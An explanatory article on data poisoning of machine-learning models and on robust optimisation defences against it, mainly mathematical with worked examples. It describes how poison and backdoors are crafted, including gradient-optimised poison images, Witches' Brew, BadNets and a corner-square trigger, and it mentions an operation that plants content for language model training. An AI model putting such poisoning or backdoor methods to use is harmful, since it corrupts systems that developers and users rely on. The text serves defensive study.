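# Robust optimisation as a defence against data poisoning, and its weaknesses

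## What data poisoning is and what training for the worst case means

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the examples so that the trained model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Robust optimisation is one family of defences. The developer fits the model to the worst data set within some distance of the one received, rather than to the received data set itself.

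Poisoning is possible because most developers get at least some of their training data by scraping the web, buying it or collecting it from users. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The best-known public case is probably Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users soon taught it to make offensive statements. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists Tay alongside the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content where language model developers may later scrape it.

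### Ordinary training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol $\theta$ stands for collectively. Given an input $x$, such as a photograph, it produces a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction is when the correct label is $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

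$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculus can give the gradient with respect to the pixels of an image instead of the parameters. Attackers and some defenders use this gradient to find the changes to an image that raise the loss fastest.

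An average loss is easy to tamper with because every example contributes to it, whoever supplied it, and badly fitted examples contribute more. With the figures above, one image with a loss of 4.6 adds as much to the total as about forty images with a loss of 0.11.

### Three kinds of poisoning

An availability attack, which many papers call "indiscriminate poisoning", lowers the model's accuracy on inputs in general. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin and was trained on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They copied one 7, labelled it 1, and changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most raised the retrained classifier's loss on a separate batch of images. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error rate from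 2–5% to 15–20%.

A targeted attack makes the model err on one chosen input without affecting its general accuracy. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) demonstrates this on modern networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker makes nearly invisible changes to a small fraction of the training images and leaves the target photograph unchanged. The attacker chooses these changes so that the gradient on the poisoned images points the same way as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target. Each ordinary training step on the poisoned images then also moves the model towards mislabelling the target.

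A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a very crude way to plant a backdoor, in which the experimenter stamps a 3×3 white square into the bottom-right corner of randomly selected training images and changes their labels to one fixed class. The attacker also needs some access after deployment, since someone has to add the trigger to the input.

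A developer can notice an availability attack because it lowers the model's measured accuracy, but a model with a backdoor or one planted mistake passes the usual tests.

### What the attacker may do

No defence could stop an attacker who can replace the whole data set, because that attacker can train the model to do anything. Papers on poisoning therefore begin by specifying what the attacker controls.

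The poisoning fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), research on backdoors has mostly assumed 5% or less, reasoning that an outsider must not alert the people building the model. The single poisoned digit image used by Biggio and colleagues is about 1% of the training set. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) allows any fraction below half. Some availability attacks on neural networks alter a large share of the training set. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) consider this a very demanding assumption in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, since in many applications an attacker could hardly reach so much of the data.

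The poison radius is the largest change the attacker may make to any one example. For images, the usual measure is the change to a single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a radius of 8 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, which most people would hardly see. The white square overwrites nine pixels completely and leaves the others alone, so a guarantee that holds for small radii does not cover it.

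In a clean-label attack, the attacker can change the inputs but not their labels. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside method.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and usually crafts poison against a substitute model in the hope that it will work on the real one. When judging a defence, it matters most whether the attacker knows about the defence itself. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences, though those defences were meant to protect a trained model from doctored inputs, not from poisoning.

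*SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, makes typical assumptions about backdoor attacks. The attacker contributes data and may change some of the images and, if the attack requires it, their labels, but does not control the model or its training. The defender controls both but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, or what the trigger looks like.

### Crafted poison and ordinary errors

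Real data sets also contain accidental errors, such as wrong labels, readings from broken sensors and freak measurements. Statisticians have studied these for decades. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) takes its motivation from John Tukey's work on robust estimation, and covers both natural outliers and an adversary who may replace a fixed fraction of the samples with any data they choose.

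Random errors tend to pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker can make every poisoned example pull the same way. The digit experiment gives some idea of how much more harmful a deliberate attack can be. It started with a 7 labelled as a 1, which is an ordinary labelling error, and Biggio and colleagues report that the optimised image did significantly more damage than such a random flip.

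Random errors are an easier test for a defence than deliberate poisoning. A defence that discards the examples with the highest loss will catch many mislabelled images, because a model that has seen mostly good data fits them badly. But it can miss a clean-label poison, which has the right label, looks normal and may have a low loss. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker making a poison can minimise any measure of oddness that a defender filters by.

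A model trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels may resist some clean-label poison. It may still learn from a thousand mislabelled photographs, because mislabelling doesn't change the pixels.

### Planning for the worst case

Preparing for the worst is a much older idea than machine learning. In work published between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each decision by its worst possible outcome and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose going out without an umbrella is worth 5 in sunshine and −9 in rain, while going out with one is worth 1 in sunshine and −5 in rain. The worst outcomes are −9 and −5, so Wald's maximin rule favours taking the umbrella. The rule ignores the probability of rain, which is both its appeal and the usual objection to it.

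Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study planning and allocation, turned the rule into a method for problems with uncertain figures. The planner lists the values the figures might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the best plan that remains acceptable for all of them. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) names a 1973 paper by Soyster as the first published study. According to *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010), interest grew sharply only in the late 1990s, with work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui and with faster algorithms.

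Robust optimisation was appealing partly because it took little computing time. Bertsimas and colleagues describe an investor choosing among ten risky assets. Eight portfolios that handled the probability of loss exactly took about 5.2 hours to compute, while 600 robust ones took under ten minutes. The exact portfolios were slightly better on the original data. When the researchers shifted the past returns at random by up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods beat the exact one every time, though this was a single trial.

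In machine learning the uncertain thing is the data. Write $D$ for the data set as the defender received it, $U(D)$ for an uncertainty set of data sets around it, and $L(\theta; D')$ for the average loss on a data set $D'$. Robust optimisation then replaces ordinary training with

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{D' \in U(D)} L(\theta; D')$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches the set for the data on which the model does worst. The outer minimisation changes the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. If the set contains only $D$, this is ordinary training. The defender hopes the set contains the clean data, because the loss on them then cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A larger set is more likely to contain the clean data, but it generally produces a model that fits them less well.

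### Three choices that separate the methods

The defence depends heavily on what the defender puts into the uncertainty set. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) allow each training image to change by up to a small fixed distance, the training radius, while its label stays the same. The training radius need not equal the poison radius, which the defender can only guess. Other methods use probability distributions near the observed one (distributionally robust optimisation), or the data sets that an attacker could have produced by poisoning a given fraction of the data.

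The defender also has to solve the inner maximisation somehow. Occasionally a formula does it. Suppose $A$ is a table of inputs, $b$ the values to predict and $w$ the coefficients of a linear model, and suppose the attacker may add to $A$ any table $E$ whose entries, squared and summed, come to at most $\gamma^2$. Then

$$\min_w \max_{\|E\|_F \le \gamma} \|(A+E)w - b\|_2 \;=\; \min_w \ \|Aw-b\|_2 + \gamma\|w\|_2$$

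and the worst case amounts to a penalty on large coefficients, with no search at all. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and finding the exact worst case for them is intractable in general. Shaham and colleagues settle for one step. They compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, move each pixel by the training radius $r$ in the direction that raises the loss, and update the parameters on the result:

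$$\tilde{x} = x + r \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This takes two passes through the network instead of the usual one, so they expect training to take twice as long. It may also train the model against something milder than the true worst case. They were concerned with doctored inputs to a trained network, not poisoned training data.

The remaining choice is whether the method models the effect of the data on training. The min–max formula does not: its inner step looks for data that the present model fits badly. Real poison does its damage by changing which model comes out of training. Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

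$$\max_{\delta} \ L(\theta^\star; V) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p^\delta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean part of the training set, $D_p^\delta$ is the attacker's part after changes $\delta$ within the permitted limits, and $V$ is a separate set of clean examples. The changes affect the outcome only through the trained parameters $\theta^\star$, so optimising them with gradients requires a hypergradient, the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to its training data. Biggio and colleagues could compute one for a small classifier and 100 images. Some defences account for how $\theta^\star$ depends on $\delta$, some approximate it, and many leave it out.

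Critics often complain that poisoning defences take too much computation and are weak against crafted poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) says a common failing of existing defences is that they are "prohibitive for standard deep learning pipelines". NIST calls adversarial training computationally demanding because it alters the inputs afresh at each step to raise the current model's loss. On the second complaint, Geiping and colleagues list defeat by adaptive attacks first among the flaws of earlier defences, and Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still judge most defences that act during training largely ineffective against clean-label poison and stealthy backdoors. Both complaints apply to filters and other defences as well as robust optimisation, and Geiping and colleagues made theirs while proposing a form of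 adversarial training.

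## Why the order of moves matters: poisoning happens before training

In the min–max formula of robust optimisation, the developer picks a model and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst data for it. A poisoning attacker moves first, corrupting the data before training begins, and the finished model is then used on ordinary inputs. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the two situations call for different defences.

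A model's life can be divided into stages. A clean distribution produces examples, something may contaminate them, the developer trains on the resulting data, and users apply the model to new inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against a change in the last stage, for instance when someone doctors the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning happens before training, and the new inputs still come from the clean distribution. Backdoors are harder to classify because the attacker acts at both stages. Contaminated samples are the subject of robust statistics, the tradition that includes Tukey's work.

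### A pessimistic formula and an optimistic one

Write $\hat P$ for the received data, treated as a distribution in which each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$, and $L(\theta; Q)$ for the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on data that follow a distribution $Q$. Distributionally robust optimisation solves

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q \in U(\hat P)} L(\theta; Q)$$

This is the earlier min–max formula with distributions in place of data sets: the learner chooses the model whose worst result is least bad. Robust statistics leads instead to

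$$\min_\theta \ \min_{Q \in R(\hat P)} L(\theta; Q)$$

The rectification set $R(\hat P)$ contains the distributions that the data might have followed before contamination. The learner searches over models and possible repairs of the data at the same time, and keeps the pair that fits best. Blanchet and colleagues call this approach optimistic. The attacker has already moved, and the received data still contain information about the clean distribution, so the learner can hope to undo the damage.

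They motivate the min–min formula with a game in which the attacker goes first:

$$\max_{\bar P \in A(P)} \ \min_{\hat\theta(\cdot)} \ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat\theta(\hat P); P)\right]$$

$P$ is the clean distribution, $A(P)$ is the set of contaminated versions the attacker can produce, and $\hat P$ is a sample from the version the attacker chooses, $\bar P$. The learner picks $\hat\theta(\cdot)$, a procedure that turns a data set into parameters, and only the loss on clean data counts. The attacker moves first, which is a disadvantage because the attacker has to foresee the learner's response. In the min–max game, the learner moves first and has that disadvantage instead.

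This motivates the min–min formula but doesn't derive it, and the game gives the learner too much of an advantage. Read literally, it lets the learner choose a procedure to suit the particular attack, even one that ignores the data and happens to output the best parameters for $P$. A real developer usually chooses a training procedure in advance, and an adaptive attacker then designs poison for it. So poisoning happens before training sets the parameters, but often after the developer has chosen the defence. The usual criterion in robust statistics reflects this order, since it rates a procedure by its error under the worst contamination.

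Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) are harsher in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*. They call the min–min formula "antithetical to a robust formulation" and complain that its supporters defend it only indirectly, by showing that it reproduces older estimators with a good record against outliers. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that it does reproduce many of them. One version yields the median. But Blanchet and colleagues offer some direct support, reporting a theorem about estimating a mean when extreme values are rare in the clean data. If the rectification set admits only distributions whose mean barely moves when a small share of the data is removed, the min–min estimate's error grows with the poisoning fraction as slowly as any method can achieve.

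### Nine zeros and a ten

Suppose a learner receives nine clean 0s and a 10 planted by an attacker, and must estimate the centre of the clean data. An estimate $c$ has a loss of $(x-c)^2$ on a point $x$. The right answer is 0, and the clean loss is $c^2$.

Ordinary training minimises the average over all ten points:

$$\frac{9c^2 + (10-c)^2}{10}$$

The derivative is zero when $18c = 2(10-c)$, which gives $c = 1$, the mean.

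Now let the learner minimise the average loss over the worst-fitted fifth of the points, which is a form of distributionally robust optimisation that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR). A fifth of ten points is two. While $c$ is below 5, the 10 fits worst and one of the 0s comes second, so the average is

$$\frac{(10-c)^2 + c^2}{2} = c^2 - 10c + 50$$

The average loss of the two worst-fitted points falls until $c = 5$, where it equals 25. Above 5, the two worst-fitted points are both 0s, and their average loss, $c^2$, rises. The minimum is therefore at $c = 5$, halfway between the clean data and the poison.

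Finally, suppose the learner can drop the one point that fits worst. Dropping the 10 leaves nine 0s, which give $c = 0$ and a loss of 0. Dropping a 0 would leave eight 0s and the 10, with a mean of $10/9 \approx 1.11$ and an average loss of about 9.88. The min–min learner chooses the option with the smaller loss and outputs $c = 0$.

| Method | Estimate | Loss on the clean data | Estimate if the poison is 1,000 instead of 10 |
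|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Worst-fitted fifth | 5 | 25 | 500 |
| Dropping the worst-fitted point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single bad point can drag the mean any distance, and it drags the worst-case estimate five times as far.

The min–min learner still does better when both learners consider the same data sets, rather than one looking at two points and the other dropping one. Both are given the fraction of poison, one point in ten, and consider every data set that deleting a single point could leave. The min–min learner again answers 0. For the min–max learner, the worst deletion removes a 0, and the best response to that is 1.11, slightly worse than ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) makes the general point that the worst case over everything that might remain after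 removing a fixed share of the data puts all its weight on the points with the largest losses. It therefore describes this kind of training as "the opposite of robust estimation".

The answer 5 can be reasonable if the 10 is genuine and comes from a small group of customers who may one day make up half of the total. An estimate of 5 has a loss of 25 whatever the mix of 0s and 10s, while an estimate of 0 would have a loss of 50 once half the values are 10s.

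### What a worst-case guarantee is worth

Robust optimisation still has a good argument on its side, and the argument does not depend on timing. Suppose that the clean distribution $P$ lies inside the uncertainty set $U(\hat P)$, and let $\theta_R$ be the parameters that robust optimisation chooses. Then

$$L(\theta_R; P) \ \le \ \max_{Q \in U(\hat P)} L(\theta_R; Q) \qquad \text{because } P \text{ is one of the } Q$$

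$$\phantom{L(\theta_R; P)} \ = \ \min_\theta \max_{Q \in U(\hat P)} L(\theta; Q) \qquad \text{because } \theta_R \text{ has the smallest worst case}$$

From the poisoned data, the developer can in principle compute an upper bound on the clean loss. The bound holds regardless of who moved first or how cleverly the attacker chose the poison, and the developer does not have to find any poisoned examples.

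*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) calculates how large the set must be when its radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Ignoring sampling error, a sufficient radius is the poisoning fraction multiplied by the distance between the poison and the clean data. In the example, this is $1/10 \times 10 = 1$. The developer seldom knows how far the poison is from the clean data, because the attacker chooses that distance.

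Farokhi then replaces the worst case with a simpler upper bound, which for linear models amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on large coefficients. He tested this on measurements of 1,599 red wines after replacing some inputs with random noise or setting some quality scores to 10, but he did not test crafted poison. The penalty helped considerably when he corrupted a large share of the data, and it reduced accuracy when he corrupted none.

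A true guarantee can still lead to a bad choice. The opponent who picks the worst-fitted fifth of the ten numbers could pick two 0s, so the all-zero distribution is in the uncertainty set and the bound applies. At $c = 5$, the clean loss is guaranteed to be at most 25, and it is 25. The ordinary estimate, $c = 1$, has a weaker guarantee of $(81+1)/2 = 41$ but a clean loss of 1.

The trouble is that a set which reaches back to the clean data also reaches equally far in other directions. Suppose the learner knows that every value lies between 0 and 10 and that the attacker may have replaced one point in ten. The set must contain ten 0s, which the learner gets by turning the 10 back into a 0. By the same rule it contains eight 0s and two 10s, which the learner gets by turning a 0 into a 10. For any estimate below 5 this second data set is the worst case, so the robust estimate is its mean, 2,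 with a guaranteed loss of

$$\frac{8 \times 2^2 + 2 \times 8^2}{10} = 16$$

Compared with ordinary training, the robust learner improves the guarantee from 17 to 16 but raises the actual clean loss from 1 to 4.

If nothing limits the data values, the guaranteed bound on the loss can be infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that a set which allows any fraction of the data to move anywhere includes distributions that place that fraction where the loss is highest. If the loss has no upper limit, every model has an infinite worst case, so the bound can't be used to choose between them. Limiting the Wasserstein distance does not help under squared loss. Moving a thousandth of the data by 1,000 gives a distance of 1 and adds about 1,000 to the average loss, while moving a millionth of the data by a million gives the same distance and adds about a million. Li and colleagues show that the worst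 case is infinite for losses that grow faster than linearly with distance.

A better-designed set would not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on contamination, essentially no well-behaved method can use a smaller set and still contain the clean distribution with high enough probability, unless it assumes something about what clean data look like. They attribute the problem to the missing assumptions, whereas Blanchet and colleagues attribute it to timing. If any distribution might be the clean one, then nine 0s and a 10 could all be clean data, and the learner has no reason to distrust the 10.

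If the learner instead knows that the clean data follow a bell curve of known width, most of the troublesome distributions drop out of the set. For a class of one-dimensional problems like this, Chan and colleagues prove that the remaining set is never wider than the interval around a classical robust estimator Huber proposed in 1964. Some doubt remains however much data the learner collects. In one of their examples, 70% of the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and 30% one centred on 5, and several different centres for the clean data fit the observations equally well. The smaller set is also generally too hard to compute with.

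The two explanations are compatible, because a learner who trains on already poisoned data can detect the poisoning only if the learner knows roughly what clean data look like.

The upper bound is most informative when the attacker can change each example only slightly, as with images poisoned within a small radius, because a small set around the poisoned data is then enough to include the clean data.

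### Moving outliers back

Dropping points is the simplest min–min method. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves suspicious points instead. The learner fits the model while moving the data, within a budget, in whatever way reduces the loss most.

The method depends on how the cost of moving a point grows with distance. The team makes this cost concave, so each further step adds less than the one before, for example by using the square root of the distance. Moving one point by 10 then costs $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, while moving ten points by 1 each costs 10. If the cost were the square of the distance, the single long move would cost 100 and the ten short ones would still cost 10. Square-root costs therefore favour what the team calls "long hauls", in which a few distant points move all the way back and the rest stay where they are.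 With squared costs, clean and corrupt points all move towards each other, and in the team's illustration the fitted line is wrong.

To estimate a centre or fit a line under absolute loss, the algorithm sorts the points by their current loss, works out how many of the worst ones the budget can cover, takes a training step on the others, and repeats. The share of points it treats as outliers changes as the model improves.

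A larger budget lets more estimates fit the data perfectly. In the example of the ten numbers, moving the 10 to 0 requires a budget of $\sqrt{10}/10 \approx 0.32$, averaged over the ten points. With that budget, only estimates very close to 0 can bring the loss down to zero. With a budget of 1.2, the learner can also move every point to 1, so 1 fits as well as 0. At 2.9, any centre from 0 to 10 fits perfectly, so the data no longer help the learner choose among them. The team chooses the budget by cross-validation, testing several budgets on data held out from training.

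They tested the method on nearly 2,000 sets of US stock option prices that a financial data firm had chosen for their serious outliers. The mean percentage error was 22.5%, against 29.4% for a standard smoothing method and 23.6% for removing outliers first and then smoothing, so most of the gain came from dealing with the outliers at all. In a second test, they multiplied some German option prices by ten and trained a neural network on the result. Their method reduced the typical error from 0.168 to 0.141 when 40% of the prices were corrupted, but made almost no difference when 20% were (0.077 against 0.075).

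Neither test involved an attacker who knew the defence, and a price multiplied by ten is fairly easy to spot. The neural network version is also a heuristic and lacks the simpler version's guarantees. Blanchet and colleagues expect moving points to work less well for classification, where the loss may respond less to such moves, and suggest giving suspicious examples less weight there.

### Rare but genuine examples

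Min–min methods treat a badly fitted data point as probably corrupt, but it may only be unusual. If the 10 in the example is genuine, a learner that drops it loses its only evidence that such values exist.

The danger grows when the learner overestimates the amount of poison. *Estimating Density Models with Truncation Boundaries using Score Matching* (2019) describes a simulation with 500 genuine points and 50 outliers, in which a filter was set to treat 20% of the data as outliers, about twice the true share. The filter removed genuine points too, and the more aggressive the setting, the worse a standard statistical model fitted held-out data. Even a correct estimate doesn't protect the learner if the filter can't cleanly separate outliers from genuine points. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that when a detector compares new data with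 a reference sample, deleting the most suspicious reference points can make normal data look less extreme than they are, which causes too many false alarms.

Rare examples often come from groups that a model already serves badly, and the evidence is mixed on whether filtering hurts those groups most. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports experiments on two text datasets, one for fact-checking and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing outliers improved accuracy for some groups that had few or no examples removed. Some of the flagged examples were labelling errors, which may explain part of the improvement. But in the fact-checking data, the filter flagged many examples from the class that contained the worst-served group, and accuracy on that class did not improve.

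### Poisoned data and a later change

A developer may face both poisoned training data and new inputs that differ from the clean data. Earlier researchers tried to cover both with a single enlarged uncertainty set around the received data. Li and colleagues object that the resulting guarantee can get worse as the number of input features grows. They also show that when the expected difference between the clean data and new inputs shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of training on the worst-fitted share of the data, which does not protect against outliers in the training data.

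Their own method deals with the two problems separately. It builds the uncertainty set around the clean distribution, although the learner sees only a poisoned sample. For the linear models they study, the worst case over later changes reduces to a penalty on large coefficients. The learner still has to fit the clean data, so at every step the algorithm replaces an average over the inputs with an estimate of that average that tolerates a limited share of arbitrary points.

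The resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the poisoning fraction, so quadrupling the fraction doubles this limit on the excess. The limit holds even if the attacker sees the whole clean sample before choosing which points to replace. The proof requires a linear model and a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

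## Distributionally robust optimisation on poisoned data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs a rule for which distributions count as near the received data. One common rule lets an imaginary adversary move examples, within a limit on the average distance, which gives a Wasserstein set. For simple models, this is equivalent to adding a familiar regularisation penalty, and poisoned examples keep their ordinary weight. The other common rule lets the adversary change only the examples' weights. The adversary then gives extra weight to examples the model fits badly, which often include the poisoned ones.

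### When the adversary moves examples

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get a prediction $w \cdot x$. Suppose the labels stay fixed and the loss is convex and Lipschitz in the prediction. Convex means that its graph never bends downwards, and Lipschitz means that it changes by at most some constant $\zeta$ when the prediction changes by 1. Absolute error meets both conditions with $\zeta = 1$, and so do the usual losses for linear classifiers. Squared error is not Lipschitz, because it gets steeper without limit.

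If the adversary moves an input from $x$ to $x'$, the prediction changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$. The most it can change per unit of distance is the size of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is the length of the vector $w$. If distance means the largest change to any one feature, it is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on that example therefore rises by at most

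$$\zeta \, \|w\|_* \, \|x' - x\|$$

The adversary may move the data by $\rho$ on average, so the average loss rises by at most $\rho \zeta \|w\|_*$.

The adversary can also get arbitrarily close to that limit. A convex curve is steepest towards its ends, so far enough out in at least one direction the slope approaches $\zeta$. The adversary takes a small fraction $m$ of the data and moves it a distance $\rho/m$ in the direction that changes the prediction fastest. The smaller the fraction, the longer the trip, and the less the flatter stretch at the start matters. In the limit

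$$\max_{Q:\, W(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} L(w; Q) \;=\; L(w; \hat P) + \rho \, \zeta \, \|w\|_*$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\hat P$ the received data. Li and colleagues build on this equality, which they take from earlier work by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Esfahani. It needs inputs that can take any value. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum, which rules out the long trips, so for images the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

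The developer no longer has to solve the inner maximisation, only add a penalty to ordinary training. Blanchet and colleagues list ridge regression and the LASSO, two standard methods that penalise large weights, among the estimators that DRO reproduces. Many developers already use such penalties to avoid overfitting, so they have something close to this defence.

### What the penalty does to poison

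The received data enter the formula only through the ordinary average, in which a poisoned example counts as much as it did before. This is easiest to see when the task is to estimate a centre $c$ under the absolute loss $|x - c|$. Moving a point by one unit raises its loss by at most 1, whatever $c$ is, and moving it away from $c$ raises the loss by exactly 1. So

$$\max_{Q:\, W(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} \ \mathbb{E}_Q|x - c| \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i - c| + \rho$$

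The penalty is a constant. It raises the worst-case loss of every candidate equally and cannot change which one is best.

Suppose the clean values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker adds two values of 100. The median moves from 2 to 3, and DRO with absolute loss returns 3 for any radius. Absolute loss limits the damage, since the mean would have jumped to 30, but DRO doesn't reduce it further. DRO doesn't help with squared loss either if the set limits the root-mean-square distance instead of the average distance. The worst-case loss is then $(\mathrm{RMSE} + \rho)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and the mean still minimises it.

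For a model with a slope, the penalty does change the answer, always by favouring smaller weights. Whether this helps depends on whether the attacker pushed the weight up or down. Suppose a model predicts $wx$ and is trained with absolute loss. Nine clean examples all have input 1 and label 1, so the right weight is 1, and the attacker supplies a tenth example. With a radius of 0.9, the robust learner minimises the average loss plus $0.9|w|$.

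| The attacker's example | Weight from ordinary training | Weight with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input 10, label 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Input −8, label 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker wants a large weight, but the penalty is too high for the learner to choose one. In the second row, the attack fails against ordinary training because the nine clean examples narrowly outweigh the bad one. Adding the penalty changes the outcome, and the robust learner ends up with a model that ignores its input.

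The second row is also the one the worst-case guarantee covers. Moving the bad input from −8 back to 1 shifts it by 9, or 0.9 averaged over ten examples, so the clean data lie inside the set. The guaranteed bound on the clean loss is 1, and the actual clean loss is 1. Ordinary training has a weaker bound of 1.8, but its clean loss is 0. In the first row the attacker changed a label, so a set with fixed labels does not contain the clean data at any radius, yet the penalty works perfectly.

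### Farokhi's proposal

The penalty that Farokhi proposed against poisoning rests on an upper bound on the worst case, not on the exact equality. An upper bound is enough for a guarantee, and it holds for any model if the developer knows how steep the loss can get as the data change. For squared error he gets such a limit by assuming that the data are bounded. If no input is larger than $X$ and no label larger than $Y$, the penalty is

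$$\rho\,(X+1)\,\|\theta\|_*^2 + \rho\, Y\, \|\theta\|_*$$

Distributionally robust optimisation guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, that the trained model's clean loss is at most its penalised training loss. The radius has to cover both the effect of the poison and sampling error, which arises because a finite sample never matches its distribution exactly.

Sampling error is a serious problem because, in Farokhi's formula, it shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/p}$, where $p$ is the total number of inputs and outputs. His wine data have 11 inputs and one output, so halving the sampling error would take $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many wines. The required radius, and with it the penalty, can therefore be large even when nobody has poisoned the data. In his experiments, he tried several penalty strengths instead of computing one from the theorem.

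He also assumes that extreme values are very rare in both the clean and the poisoned examples, and that the attacker draws each poisoned example independently from one fixed distribution. So the theorem does not cover an attacker who studies the clean sample first and places each poisoned example accordingly.

Besides the wine data, Farokhi used house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods and 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, from which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half. He poisoned the Boston data by replacing the inputs of some records with random noise of variance 100, and the census data by reversing some of the income labels. The penalised models did better than the unpenalised ones on both poisoned data sets. He plots these results for different poisoning fractions and penalties.

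This is fairly weak evidence that the penalty defends against an attacker, because someone who knew about it could look for poison like that in the second row of the table. Farokhi compared penalties only with each other and with no penalty, so we also can't tell from his experiments whether a simpler remedy, such as discarding the worst-fitted records, would have done better.

### When the adversary changes the weights

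In a reweighting set, as Blanchet and colleagues explain it, the adversary has a budget for changing the relative importance of the examples. It cannot invent an example or alter one. The simplest budget gives CVaR. No example may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, so the worst the adversary can do is to put all the weight on the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the data. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, then

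$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;=\; \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(L_i - \eta,\, 0) \right\}$$

The number $\eta$ is a cut-off. At its best value, a share $\alpha$ of the examples have losses above it, and only those contribute to the sum.

Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1, and the last, which is mislabelled, has a loss of 4.6. The ordinary average is 0.64. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a cut-off of 1, the formula gives $1 + 3.6/2 = 2.8$, the average of the two largest losses. The mislabelled example's weight rises from a tenth in ordinary training to a half, and the eight well-fitted examples get no weight.

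Developers accept this because they want a model that works for everyone. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR. This bound holds even if the developer does not know what the groups are. The paper also studies $\chi^2$-DRO, in which the budget limits the squared changes to the weights. An example's weight then grows in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the cut-off, so the worst-fitted examples count the most.

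CVaR can give poisoned examples more weight than their share of the data. If the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most $\alpha$ and the poisoned examples are the worst fitted, they receive $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the total weight. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, they receive half the weight at $\alpha = 10\%$ and all of it at $\alpha = 5\%$.

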